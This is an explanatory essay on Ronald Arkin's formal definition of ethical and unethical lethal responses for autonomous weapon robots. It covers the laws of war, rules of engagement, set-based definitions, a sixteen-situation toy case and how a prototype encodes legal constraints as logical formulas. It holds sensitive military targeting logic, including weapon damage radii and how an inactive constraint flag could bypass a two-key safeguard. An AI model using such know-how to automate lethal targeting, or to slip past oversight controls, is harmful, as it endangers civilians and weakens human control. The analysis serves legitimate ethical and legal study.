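# How to define ethical and unethical lethal responses of a robot

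## The proposal and the law behind it

Some weapons can pick a target and attack it without further human instruction. Keeping such a weapon within the law requires a test for which attacks it may make. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed one in 2007. Roughly, a robot's lethal response (any action that includes the use of potentially deadly force) is ethical if it satisfies constraints taken from the international law on conduct in armed conflict and from the military's orders on the use of force, and unethical if it breaks any of them.

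In a hypothetical case, a robot aircraft armed with a missile patrols a district in wartime, under orders to attack enemy fighters there. Its cameras detect six men with rifles standing against the outer wall of a clinic. The robot could fire at once, wait until the men walk away from the wall, use a smaller weapon, circle and report, or do nothing. The definition has to sort the lethal options into ethical and unethical ones, given what the robot has detected. It does not have to rank them or settle whether killing these men would help win the war. The classification still depends on whether the men are enemy fighters or the clinic's guards, how many patients are behind the wall, what the blast would do to them, and whether a commander has forbidden strikes near medical buildings.

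The proposal uses "autonomous" and "ethical" in weaker senses than usual. Philosophers tend to reserve "autonomous" for beings with free will and moral agency. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin uses the roboticist's sense, in which a machine that has been given its task can designate and engage a target without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships already does this in a limited way, searching for, tracking and firing at targets by itself. Arkin adds that such machines have no moral agency and that a human must always bear the responsibility for their use. His technical sense of "ethical" therefore describes the robot's response rather than the robot.

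### Where the proposal came from

Arkin proposed the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. That was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He told the magazine that the subject had been "a hard sell" and that he was surprised the Army didn't laugh him out of the room when he first raised it.

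Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public, and then the design of a robot controller that would follow the laws of war. The survey closed in October 2007. More than half of the respondents (56%) found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Respondents were more willing to apply a standard to robots the more concrete it was. They were most willing to apply the laws of war and least willing to apply "additional moral standards". This is consistent with Arkin's choice of the laws of war as the standard for his controller, but supports it only weakly. The typical respondent was a technically minded American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, and only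 11% of the sample were women.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's web page for the project, calls the controller "an artificial conscience". The engineering is more modest than that phrase suggests and consists of limits on what the robot may do. Arkin set out the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the report to a wider audience in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), which quotes its conclusion, where Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

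Three conference papers followed in 2008, out of order. Part III, on representation and architecture, appeared in Palo Alto in January. Part I, on motivation and philosophy, and Part II, on the mathematics, including the definition, followed in March, in Amsterdam and Memphis respectively. In Part I, *Governing lethal behavior*, Arkin (2008) says the purpose is to ensure that robots do not behave illegally or unethically in battle. By 2009 his group had built a prototype and run it on a simulated aircraft, and in May 2009 he published the whole argument as a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

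The book drew both respect and suspicion. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of the book for the website Just Security, prints comments by two human rights lawyers, Philip Alston and Sarah Knuckey. Alston grants that nobody else had made the case for ethical autonomy in lethal machines so systematically. But he also charges that years of Defense Department money for this research helped ease the consciences of people determined to minimise their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a project funded this way and get "little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the department would ever use his design. This only partly answers Alston, because research can reassure people even if nobody installs the software. Arkin did not, however, use the work to argue for early deployment. Arkin (2015) backed a moratorium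 on developing and deploying these weapons until researchers could show that they protect civilians better, which he believes researchers can eventually do.

### The law on conduct in war

The Laws of War, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, govern how the parties to a war fight it. Much of this law is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

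The law on conduct in war is separate from the law on the decision to go to war. Lawyers keep them separate so that soldiers on both sides have the same duties and protections in battle, even when one side's country has invaded the other's. Arkin draws his constraints only from the law on conduct. Every lethal response by a robot in an aggressor's army could therefore be "ethical" in his sense, which is one reason to doubt that lawful and ethical are the same.

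The law relies mainly on four principles. *Military necessity* permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, provided that no other rule forbids it. A commander therefore cannot use necessity to excuse an attack on the patients in the clinic, even if their deaths would help him.

The principle of *humanity* forbids suffering and destruction beyond what the military purpose requires. It is the basis for the bans on certain weapons and for the protection of anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. If one of the six men drops his rifle and raises his hands, the robot may no longer attack him.

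*Distinction*, which Arkin calls discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The clinic is not a military objective. It would lose its protection only if someone used it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its medical work, and the attacker would normally still have to give a warning first. Six rifles by the wall do not show that anyone has used the clinic this way, because the law allows it to post armed guards.

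Suppose, though, that the men are enemy fighters. The missile would be aimed at them but would also kill patients. The rule of *proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It does not require the two sides to suffer similar losses, though people often think it does. An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so one that turns out badly is not unlawful for that reason alone. The treaties do not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

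Some of these principles are much harder to program than others. Whether a man has surrendered is close to a yes-or-no question once the facts are clear, though they often aren't. Deciding whether four dead patients are excessive for six dead fighters requires comparing unlike things, and experienced officers may disagree about it given the same facts. Distinction, which looks easier, is also contested. Knuckey points out, in her comment in Park, that lawyers had spent a decade in heated debate over what distinction and direct participation in hostilities mean. Alston doubts more generally that anyone can reduce the laws of war to programmable formulae.

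Arkin replies that battlefield ethics should be easier to build into a machine than ethics in general. He has a point, because soldiers and lawyers have already written much of it down, while there is no agreed code for ordinary life. This gives him a text to start from, but somebody still has to decide how to interpret each disputed term, and the robot will apply that interpretation every time.

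### Orders on top of the law

In addition to the treaties, armies issue rules of engagement, which are military orders that define when, where and how troops may or must use force. These orders must stay within the Laws of War, but they also reflect policy and the particular mission.

Orders can narrow what the law allows but never widen it. Let L be the set of lethal responses that the law allows in a given situation, and R the set that the current orders allow. The robot may choose only from the overlap, L ∩ R, which can never be larger than L. If a commander bans all strikes within, say, 300 metres of a medical building, the shot at the six men is no longer in R, so the robot may not take it, even though a lawyer might have approved it. If he instead orders the robot to shoot every adult in the district, he adds responses to R that are not in L, so the robot still may not choose them.

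Park reports that Arkin starts with two rules for lethal force. The rules of engagement must oblige the robot to engage, and the engagement must not conflict with the laws of war. Permission to fire is therefore not enough, and in this respect the robot has less freedom than a soldier, who is often allowed to fire but may decide not to. A commander who rewrites the rules of engagement can also change whether the same shot counts as ethical, even if the law and the facts on the ground stay the same. That is odd in the everyday sense of "ethical", but it is an ordinary description of what an army expects of its soldiers.

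### How a robot gets from sensing to shooting

Arkin came to the problem from behaviour-based robotics, on which he had published a textbook in 1998, and his definition uses that field's central concept, the behaviour. A behaviour is a mapping from a stimulus, which the robot detects with its sensors, to a response, which is the action it takes. An obstacle-avoidance behaviour, for example, takes the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle and returns a turn away from it, sharper as the obstacle gets closer. A robot usually runs several behaviours at once and combines their outputs into a single movement.

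Control of this kind is *reactive*. It links sensing directly to action, with little or no stored model of the world, so it is fast but does not consider later consequences. *Deliberative* control builds a model of the surroundings, works out the consequences of possible actions and chooses a plan. That takes time, and the plan may be out of date by the time the robot acts on it. Many robots therefore combine the two. In a typical hybrid, a planner decides where to go and which behaviours to switch on, while the reactive layer controls the robot's actions over the next fraction of a second. Arkin's 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior: Embedding Ethics in a Hybrid Deliberative/Reactive Robot Architecture*, concerns a hybrid of this kind.

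Mappings from stimulus to response are useful for the definition because the law can be applied to them. Firing a missile is a response, and the sight of armed men by a wall is a stimulus. Park describes Arkin's basic move as putting a set of constraints on the mappings, so that a given sensory input can lead only to actions that violate none of them. Each pair of situation and response can then be checked against the constraints without asking what the robot intended, or whether it has intentions at all. The same check would work whether an engineer wrote the mapping by hand or a learning algorithm produced it. The weak point is the stimulus, because the robot relies on its sensors and software, which may misidentify the six men.

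### Bounded morality

Arkin borrows a modest aim, "bounded morality", from Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006). A machine with bounded morality behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits within the constraints that its designers predicted, so Arkin does not claim that his robot would act well in general. *Why Machine Ethics?* suggests that engineers would arrive at such a machine by treating ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. They would have to find the right constraints and the right formulas for resolving conflicts between them. They would also have to decide how specific to make each constraint ("Obey posted speed limits" or "Never cause harm to a human being"), and whether to make it hard, so that the machine never violates it, or soft, so that it may give way to other goals.

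In that article the phrase reads at least as much like a caution as a recommendation, and the engineers' approach is one of several discussed. Arkin turned it into a programme, defining bounded morality as adherence to moral standards within the situations a system was designed for (Arkin, 2015). In his case these are specific battlefield missions, such as room clearing, operations against snipers, and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He would also limit the machines to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to meet civilians. Arkin argues that under these conditions a robot would not need a human's full moral faculties, though he expects success to come "not soon and not easily".

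Bounded morality makes the constraints easier to write. A robot that guards a strip of land closed to civilians will rarely have to tell a farmer from a fighter, and its designers can leave out most of what a soldier on a city street has to know. But this works only while the situation stays within the bounds, which can't be guaranteed on a mission. There may be a child in the room that the robot is clearing, for example. Allen and colleagues themselves remark that engineers often find they cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, partly because hundreds of people build its parts and no one person may understand the whole. Someone therefore still has to make sure that the robot does not use lethal force outside the bounds.

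Reaching a verdict on the missile and the clinic therefore takes several steps. Someone has to state the definition exactly enough to apply it, and then turn treaties and orders into constraints that a machine can check. The robot needs a way to check each proposed response against those constraints before it acts, including the difficult one on excessive civilian harm. These checks work only if the robot has recognised the situation correctly and the constraints cover it. Where they might not cover it, commanders can restrict where the robot operates and which targets it may attack, and testers can try to find out how often it still makes mistakes. The last step is to ask whether a killing that satisfies every constraint is ethical, a question that Alston's objection already touches on.

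## Stating the definition

Arkin's definition sorts a robot's responses into sets, so it depends on an exact account of what a response is and how the robot produces one. The account starts with a single thing the robot detects and builds up to everything the robot does at a given moment.

### From a stimulus to a response

A stimulus, s, is something that the robot's perception has picked out. Arkin represents it as a pair, s = (p, λ), where p is the perceptual class the software assigns to the object ("combatant", say, or "noncombatant") and λ is the certainty of that classification. If the aircraft near the clinic classes one of the six men as a combatant with a certainty of 0.8 (an invented figure), the stimulus is (combatant, 0.8). S is the set of all stimuli that the robot can interpret, and it contains only the classes that the designers included. A robot with no class for "clinic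 guard" will class a guard as something else, however good its cameras are.

Arkin writes a behaviour as β(s) = r, where s is a stimulus and r comes from the range R of possible responses. When the stimulus strength λ is below a threshold τ, the behaviour returns the null response, ∅, and the robot does nothing. Above the threshold, β can be any function. An engineer could therefore write a β that maps (noncombatant, 0.99) to a missile launch, and only the constraints can rule that out.

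For the combined result of several behaviours, Arkin writes

ρ = C(G * B(S))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. S now stands for the list of stimuli present at this moment, B is the list of behaviours, and B(S) is the list of candidate responses those behaviours produce. G is a list of gains, which give some candidates more weight than others. C is the coordination function, which merges the weighted candidates into ρ, the one overt response the robot carries out.

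In an invented example, a route-following behaviour proposes a turn of 10 degrees to the right, with a gain of 1, and a hill-avoidance behaviour proposes 30 degrees to the left, with a gain of 2. A coordination function that takes the weighted average returns (10 × 1 − 30 × 2) / 3, or about 17 degrees to the left. Averaging doesn't work for weapons, because the aircraft can't partly launch a missile. For those, the function has to pick one proposal and discard the rest.

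Merging can also make a response unlawful when none of the separate proposals was. An attack behaviour might propose firing an unguided rocket at an enemy truck straight ahead, while the hill-avoidance behaviour turns the aircraft left. If the robot does both at once, the rocket may hit the clinic. The constraints therefore have to apply to the merged response ρ, because checking each behaviour separately could miss the problem. One of Arkin's designs nonetheless aims to make every behaviour produce ethical output by itself. He describes it as "initial thoughts" and says it needs more research before anyone can fully formalise it.

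Arkin uses C for both the coordination function and the constraint set, which are unrelated. He also uses S for the set of interpretable stimuli, the stimuli currently present, and the situations the robot may encounter. From here on, C means only the constraint set, and a situation means everything relevant that the robot discerns at one time.

### The sets of responses

The definition itself takes only a few subtractions. P, a capital rho, is the set of all overt responses that the robot could produce.

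| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Every response in every discernible situation |
| P_lethal | The members of P that include potentially deadly force |
| P_l-ethical | The members of P_lethal that satisfy C |
| P_l-unethical = P_lethal − P_l-ethical | All other lethal responses |
| P_permissible = P − P_l-unethical | Every non-lethal response, plus the ethical lethal ones |

Each member of these sets has to be a response in a particular situation. The robot makes the same physical movement whether it launches the missile at six fighters on an empty road or at the same six beside the clinic. If P contained only movements, without their situations, this movement would be both ethical and unethical. Arkin avoids this by giving each lethal response two subscripts, ρ_lethal-ij, where i is the behaviour that produced it and j is the situation.

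Every lethal response either satisfies C or is unethical, with no middle category for doubtful shots. All non-lethal responses are permissible and do not have to satisfy C.

Satisfying C would mean little if C could be any list of constraints. A robot whose only constraint was "do not fire on hospitals" could satisfy it while shooting prisoners. Arkin's 2009 wording therefore requires constraints that are "derived from and span" the Laws of War and the rules of engagement, for all the discernible situations the robot might encounter. "Derived from" means that each constraint must have a legal or military source. "Span" means that the constraints must cover those situations, which is much harder to achieve because the designers have to anticipate the situations before they can write constraints for them.

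The word "discernible" limits what the definition requires. If the robot cannot tell guards from fighters, a guard by the wall and a fighter by the wall are one discernible situation, and the same verdict applies to both. The robot could then kill the guard and still satisfy the definition. Much therefore depends on what the designers enable the robot to discern, and the definition sets no minimum for this.

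### The five requirements

An engineer needs to know what the controller must do as well as how to label its output. Arkin sets five requirements in Part II of the 2008 papers.

1. Lethal force may result only in situations that C covers. This is the closed-world rule.
2. Only permissible responses may reach the robot's motors and weapons. They are either non-lethal or ethical and lethal.
3. The design must block every unethical lethal response. It can replace the response with the null response, turn it into something acceptable (for example by removing the lethal part), or prevent the behaviours from ever producing it.
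4. Before the robot uses lethal force, at least one constraint from the rules of engagement must oblige it to do so in that situation.
5. The constraints must make the robot comply with distinction and proportionality.

Requirements 2 and 3 are logically equivalent. Every response is either permissible or both unethical and lethal, so allowing only the permissible ones means blocking the rest. Requirement 3 is still useful because it gives the engineer a choice of methods. A check that replaces a launch with the null response is simple and can be added to an existing robot. Building the constraints into the behaviours from the start prevents the robot from proposing the launch at all, but does not solve the problem of the rocket and the hill, in which harmless parts combine into a harmful response.

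Although distinction and proportionality are already part of the law from which the constraints come, requirement 5 adds a check on the people who write C. They might encode several hundred rules correctly, and the robot might obey all of them and still kill far too many bystanders for the military gain. Under requirement 5, they would then have to conclude that C is wrong.

Requirement 4 goes furthest beyond the law because the robot must have an obligation to fire, not just permission. The law rarely requires anyone to kill a particular person. People must give the robot this obligation. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin compares this to a soldier's position. The robot must have a mission, any lethal action must support it, and in this sense a human remains in the loop "at the highest level".

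How much control Requirement 4 gives people depends on how narrowly they write the robot's orders. A robot that needed a human order for each shot would not be autonomous in Arkin's sense, so its obligation must usually come from a standing order, which a commander issues before the mission and which covers people he has never seen. An order to engage "all enemy fighters in the district" obliges the robot to attack any fighter it identifies there. Requirement 4 then does little to limit the attacks inside the district, although it still prevents the robot from extending its mission elsewhere.

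### A case with sixteen situations

Suppose a robot aircraft can discern only whether it has identified its target as an enemy fighter, whether a protected site is near the target, whether the target is inside the mission area, and whether a commander has ordered it to engage such targets. These four yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations. Assume that C covers all 16 and contains three prohibitions and one obligation. The robot may not fire at a target it has not identified, at one near a protected site, or at one outside the mission area. It must engage the kind of target that the commander has ordered it to engage.

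A missile launch is ethical in only one of the 16 situations. In that situation, which lies inside the mission area, the robot has identified the target, there is no protected site near the target, and there is an order. The table shows it with the four situations that differ from it in a single feature.

| Target identified | Protected site near | Inside mission area | Engagement ordered | Missile launch |
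|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ethical |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Unethical |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unethical |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Unethical |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Unethical |

The other 11 situations fail on two or more features. If the six men at the clinic are identified fighters whom the robot has orders to attack, a launch is unethical while they are at the clinic. It becomes ethical once they have walked far enough down the road from the clinic, and unethical again if they leave the district or the commander withdraws the order.

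Suppose that in each of the 16 situations the robot can launch the missile, circle and report, or do nothing. P then has 16 × 3 = 48 members, of which 16 are lethal. One of those is ethical and 15 are unethical. That leaves 48 − 15 = 33 permissible responses, which are the 32 non-lethal ones and the one ethical launch.

Requiring all four answers to permit firing gives some protection against mistakes. In the one situation where firing is ethical, any single mistake makes the robot hold fire. A single mistake can cause a launch in only four of the other 15 situations, and the rest require at least two. But a real patrol does not spend equal time in each of the 16 situations. A robot that spends a whole night inside its mission area, under a standing order and far from any clinic, already has three of the four answers it needs to fire, so mistaking a farmer for a target is enough to make it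 launch a missile.

The case also leaves out the law's requirement of proportionality. In the situation where a launch is ethical, ten farm workers might be standing beside the fighter, and none of the four features would record their presence. A fifth feature, "expected civilian harm is excessive", would be easy to add to the table but hard to evaluate, and its value can change with the weapon, the angle and the moment of firing. The toy robot is also stricter than the law about buildings, because this C forbids every attack near a clinic and the law does not.

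### One response or a whole behaviour

Arkin's sentence leaves unclear whether "ethical" describes a single launch in a single situation or the behaviour that produces launches. He introduces P_lethal as a set of responses, but then calls its ethical subset a set of "ethical lethal behaviors", and the test is whether, "for all discernible S", any lethal response that a behaviour produces satisfies C. If the test applies to the behaviour, it would pass only if it never produced a lethal response that violated C in any situation.

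Testing each response can give a different verdict from testing the whole behaviour. Suppose a behaviour fires whenever the robot has identified the target and has an order, regardless of protected sites and the mission area. It fires in four of the 16 situations, and three of those launches are unethical. If the test applies to responses, the fourth launch, on an empty road inside the mission area, is still ethical. If it applies to behaviours, even that lawful launch fails, because of what the same software would have done in the other three situations.

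Testing single responses fits the rest of the formalism better, because Arkin subtracts sets of responses from one another and his requirements concern what the robot may do in a given situation. Testing single responses also matches how people judge soldiers. If a soldier fires lawfully on Monday and would have fired unlawfully on Tuesday, Monday's shot was still lawful, though his commander would have good reason to disarm him.

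An engineer deciding whether to install the behaviour should still care about all the situations, and can define an ethical behaviour as one that produces no unethical lethal response in any discernible situation. This standard is very demanding. In the toy case, a behaviour either fires or holds fire in each of the 16 situations, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible behaviours. Only two meet this standard, one that fires only in the single situation that allows it and one that never fires.

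The phrase "a subset" is a smaller slip. Arkin says that a subset of P_lethal can be considered the set of ethical lethal behaviours if its members pass the test. The literal wording allows the empty set, because it has no members that could fail. P_l-unethical would then contain every lethal response, including lawful ones. He clearly means the subset that contains all the responses that pass. Subtracting P_l-ethical from P_lethal gives the set of unethical responses only if P_l-ethical is complete in this way.

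### Shots that no rule forbids or requires

The wording is hardest to apply to the last row of the table. The robot has identified an enemy fighter inside the mission area, with no protected site nearby, but nobody has ordered an attack. Launching the missile would break no prohibition, and the robot has no obligation to fulfil. Does the launch satisfy C?

If satisfying a constraint means not breaking it, then the launch satisfies an obligation that doesn't apply, because such an obligation can't be broken. The launch would then be ethical, and P_l-ethical would have two members in the toy case. But requirement 4 forbids the launch because no constraint obliges the robot to make it, so the set of "permissible" responses would include one that the robot may not carry out.

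The prototype that Arkin's group built treats obligations differently. Its software counts the prohibitions as satisfied when none of them applies, and the obligations as satisfied when at least one of them applies. If no obligation applies, it suppresses the lethal response. On this interpretation, the launch fails C and is unethical, which agrees with requirement 4 and with the count of one situation in 16.

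Combining the definition with the requirements gives a single test. A lethal response is ethical in a situation if C covers the situation, the response breaks no prohibition, and at least one obligation requires the robot to engage that target. The obligation must apply to the specific target because an order to attack one man should not permit the robot to shoot the man beside him.

The trigger interpretation is better for building a robot, but under it "unauthorised" would be a better word than "unethical". A soldier in the same position might lawfully fire at the same fighter, and few people would call the shot unethical merely because it was optional. Arkin uses "ethical" even more loosely in another component, which keeps a running total that he calls guilt. The total rises with circumstances such as civilian deaths, and once it exceeds a set maximum, P_l-ethical becomes empty. From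 then on the robot has no ethical lethal responses, even against a target that the law allows and its orders require it to attack. This may be a sensible precaution after a bad mistake, but it makes the verdict depend on what happened earlier in the mission, as well as on the law, the orders and the present situation.

Requirement 4 also means that whoever writes the orders has to change "may engage" to "must engage" or leave that use of force out, because armies phrase many rules of engagement as permissions.

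### Holding fire

In Arkin's scheme, a failure to fire is never unethical, whatever the orders were. P_l-unethical is a subset of P_lethal, and doing nothing is not lethal, so the null response is always in P_permissible. This is unexpected, because Arkin describes an obligation as a constraint that requires a behaviour. An obligation can help to make a shot ethical, but a robot that ignores the obligation by not firing has still not acted unethically.

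This is why the behaviour that never fires was one of the two that passed. A robot with a broken trigger also meets the definition, as does an army that never deploys its robots. This is much less absurd in a definition of acceptable lethal responses than it would be in a definition of a good soldier, because the purpose here is to identify attacks that must not happen, and a robot that never fires makes no such attacks. An army can separately measure how well its robots hit their targets, as military performance.

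The asymmetry is also useful for safety. If failing to fire also counted as unethical, the controller could face situations in which every option was wrong, and it would need a way to compare a wrongful killing with a wrongful refusal. Under Arkin's definition, ∅ is always permissible, so the robot can hold fire when an order conflicts with the law, the constraints give no clear answer, or the software fails halfway through a check.

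But holding fire is not always harmless. Suppose fighters are about to enter the clinic and shoot the patients, and the aircraft could stop them on an empty stretch of road with no risk to anyone else. The robot has orders to protect the clinic, but for whatever reason it does nothing, and the patients die. Its response was permissible. Most people would think that a human guard who did the same without good cause had failed morally as well as professionally.

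The natural fix is to add a category of wrongful omissions, containing each null response in a situation where C obliges the robot to fire. This would record the failure at the clinic, but it would also press the designers to make the robot fire more readily, since they could no longer treat a refusal as faultless. That is a serious drawback for a machine that may misidentify people. A better compromise might be to leave P_l-unethical as it is and have the robot report every refused obligation to a human, who can then judge whether it was a failure. Arkin's group takes a step in this direction. When their software blocks a lethal response, it reports to the planner and the operator which constraints caused the refusal.

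A permissible null response at one moment also doesn't commit the robot to restraint at the next, even though the phrase "does nothing" might suggest that it does. In the prototype, an aircraft whose lethal response is suppressed resumes flying and searching, and may propose the same attack seconds later if it detects the target again.

### What counts as lethal

These verdicts apply only to members of P_lethal, so it matters a great deal which responses belong to that set. Launching a missile at a person clearly belongs and turning a camera clearly does not, but warning shots, rubber bullets, stun weapons, tear gas and driving a heavy vehicle at someone are less clear.

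A definition could count a response as lethal only if its purpose is to kill, which would exclude warning shots and weapons designed to incapacitate. This fits poorly with a formalism that represents stimuli and responses but not intentions. It would also let a weapon's label determine whether its use counts as lethal. The US Defense Department does not require its "non-lethal" weapons to have zero probability of killing, and a rubber bullet can kill at short range.

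The phrase "potentially deadly force" suggests a broader definition that covers any use of force that could realistically kill. It would usually include a warning shot with live ammunition, since the falling bullet could hit someone. This reading is safer, but under requirement 4 the robot would need an obligation to use lethal force before it could fire a warning shot. Without such an obligation, it could neither fire a warning shot nor attack. If an obligation to attack did apply, the controller might fire the missile without warning first. Commanders could avoid this by writing a separate obligation for warnings, with its own prohibitions, such as one on warning shots near crowds, but they would then have to foresee when warnings make sense.

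Excluding warning shots from P_lethal removes that difficulty but creates a worse one, because they would then be permissible everywhere, with no check against C. The robot could fire over the heads of a crowd outside the clinic any number of times, and the shots would be permissible under the definition even if the crowd panicked and crushed a child.

The same gap exists for acts that are unlawful but not lethal. International law bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it bans tear gas as a method of warfare. Blinding a soldier with a laser doesn't normally kill him, so under the definition it would be a non-lethal and therefore permissible response for a robot. The definition also doesn't cover a drone that kills no one itself but sends a target's coordinates to a gun crew ten kilometres away. "Permissible" therefore means only that a response is not an unethical lethal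 one, and a permissible response may still be unlawful.

Arkin could extend the definition to non-lethal harm without changing its structure. In a 2017 interview for the robotics site Robohub, Weng asked him whether the framework could also regulate service robots with risky but non-lethal behaviours. Arkin said he believed so, and that the architecture was meant to be general. For a military robot, a larger set of harmful responses, including blinding, gassing and directing other people's fire, would replace P_lethal. The subtractions would stay the same, but requirement 4 would have to change, since few people would want a robot to wait for a duty to kill before it could use a stun weapon. The designers would also have to add constraints to C for the many rules in the Laws of War about non-lethal harm.

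## Turning the law into constraints

Lawyers write the rules of war for people, who use their own knowledge to interpret them. Soldiers can follow the order "Do not attack hospitals" because they already know roughly what a hospital is and what counts as attacking one. Software needs a formula that is either true or false in each situation. Arkin's group stored every rule as a short record built around such a formula, and the examples in their prototype show how a rule can change when it is translated into a formula.

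### What a constraint contains

The table lists the fields of a record, filled in with the prototype's rule on cultural property.

| Field | What it holds | Cultural-property example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of War |
| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The rule in ordinary language | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
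| Active flag | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Classification | The principle behind the rule | Blank in the group's example, though distinction would fit |
| Logical form | The condition that triggers the rule | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both halves of the logical form are true, the prohibition applies and the software blocks the launch.

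The type, the active flag and the logical form determine the verdict, while the classification only affects the order of the checks. The origin and the descriptions let an operator learn why the robot held fire. Arkin's group also intended the descriptions for a "responsibility advisor", which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) to advise operators about their responsibility before a mission. The software doesn't check that the descriptions match the logical form, so if an engineer pasted a treaty article into the description but wrote a logical form that encoded a different rule, the robot would follow the logical form.

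Suppose the active prohibitions have the logical forms F₁ to Fₘ and the active obligations have the logical forms O₁ to Oₙ. Together they allow a launch only if this is true:

NOT (F₁ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR … OR Oₙ)

Adding a prohibition can only block launches. Adding an obligation can allow a launch that nothing required before, but never one that a prohibition blocks. Some drafting mistakes are therefore more dangerous than others. If a prohibition is too broad, the robot holds fire when the law would let it shoot, but if it is too narrow or missing, the robot may carry out an unlawful attack. A missing obligation only keeps the robot from firing, while an overly broad one exposes more people to attack.

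### Stored law and mission orders

The design keeps treaties and orders in separate databases because treaties change over decades, while orders can change overnight. *Long-term memory* holds the constraints from the Laws of War and the standing rules of engagement, which stay in force from one mission to the next. *Short-term memory* holds the orders for the current mission. Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, so every obligation to fire must come from mission orders.

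A commander might add three orders to the short-term memory of the aircraft near the clinic. The first forbids it to engage anyone outside the district, the second forbids strikes within 300 metres of a medical building, and the third obliges it to engage groups of enemy fighters. A commander who takes over next week can drop the 300-metre order without changing the constraints that come from the treaties.

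Changing the stored law requires special "two-key" permission, which normally means that two people must agree. The active flag could be a way round this safeguard. It lets planners select the orders that matter for a mission and lets the system record an operator's override. But an inactive prohibition has no effect on the robot's behaviour, so switching it off is equivalent to deleting it for that mission. An army that requires two keys to change the text of the stored law should also require them to change its flags.

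### The cultural-property rule

The prototype's list of protected buildings (religious, artistic, scientific and charitable ones, plus historic monuments) closely follows Article 27 of the regulations annexed to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. That article requires attackers to spare these buildings only "as far as possible" and only while nobody is using them for military purposes. The prototype's description omits both qualifications.

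The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property is more detailed. It protects property of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people, and it bans acts of hostility directed against that property unless military necessity imperatively requires them. A protocol of 1999 narrows the exception for the states that have joined it. The attacker may rely on it only if the property's function has turned it into a military objective and there is no feasible alternative that would bring a similar advantage. As a formula, that prohibition would look roughly like this:

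TargetIsCulturalProperty AND NOT (MadeIntoMilitaryObjective AND NoFeasibleAlternative)

The prototype's constraint is too wide because it forbids attacks on anyone near the museum, while the treaty protects only the museum. If enemy soldiers stand in the street outside, the treaty doesn't make them immune, although the attacker still has to consider the damage to the building. If they fire from the roof, the treaty may even allow an attack on the museum, but the prototype still forbids one.

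This may well be deliberate caution, and it would often be a sensible order, but if so, the origin field is wrong. In one of the group's simulations, the robot refuses to attack enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery because the software treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Few cemeteries have great importance for the heritage of every people. A commander who doesn't want to bomb funerals can forbid it in the rules of engagement, and the record should then name those rules as the source. Otherwise an operator who reads the robot's explanation will believe that the law required the refusal.

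The same constraint is also too narrow. The 1954 convention covers movable property, such as paintings and manuscripts, but the constraint covers only landmarks, so it would not protect a lorry carrying a museum's collection to safety. The formula also ignores the choice of weapon. The group gave its simulated weapons hypothetical damage figures, including a structural damage radius of 10 feet for a Hellfire missile and 500 feet for a GBU-12 bomb. If "proximity" means 100 feet (an invented figure), the constraint forbids firing a Hellfire at a target 50 feet from a monument, even though on these figures the missile would not damage the monument. It doesn't forbid dropping a GBU-12 on a target 400 feet away, even though the bomb would damage it. No single distance can fix both mistakes, because the right distance depends on the weapon.

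The condition TargetDiscriminated leaves another gap. If the robot has not identified the target, the formula is false and the prohibition doesn't apply. A separate check stops the prototype from firing at unidentified targets, so the gap does no harm there. If an engineer copied the constraint into a system without that check, the constraint would protect monuments only when the robot had identified its target.

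### Hospitals and their exception

The prototype's description of the hospital rule is almost word for word Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances be the object of attack". The description includes nothing from Article 19, under which a hospital can lose this protection if it is used for harmful acts and a warning has been ignored. The warning must set a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, and neither does keeping small arms taken from them that have not yet been handed over.

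In the simulations, the hospital rule also works differently from the cultural one. When the robot finds an enemy convoy close to a hospital, it looks for a position from which it can bomb the convoy without damaging the hospital, instead of refusing outright. Testing for predicted damage solves the problem of fixed distances, but the rule is still stricter than Article 18, which concerns attacks *on* hospitals. If a strike on the convoy would break some of the hospital's windows, the law would treat this as a matter of precautions and proportionality, but the prototype forbids that damage.

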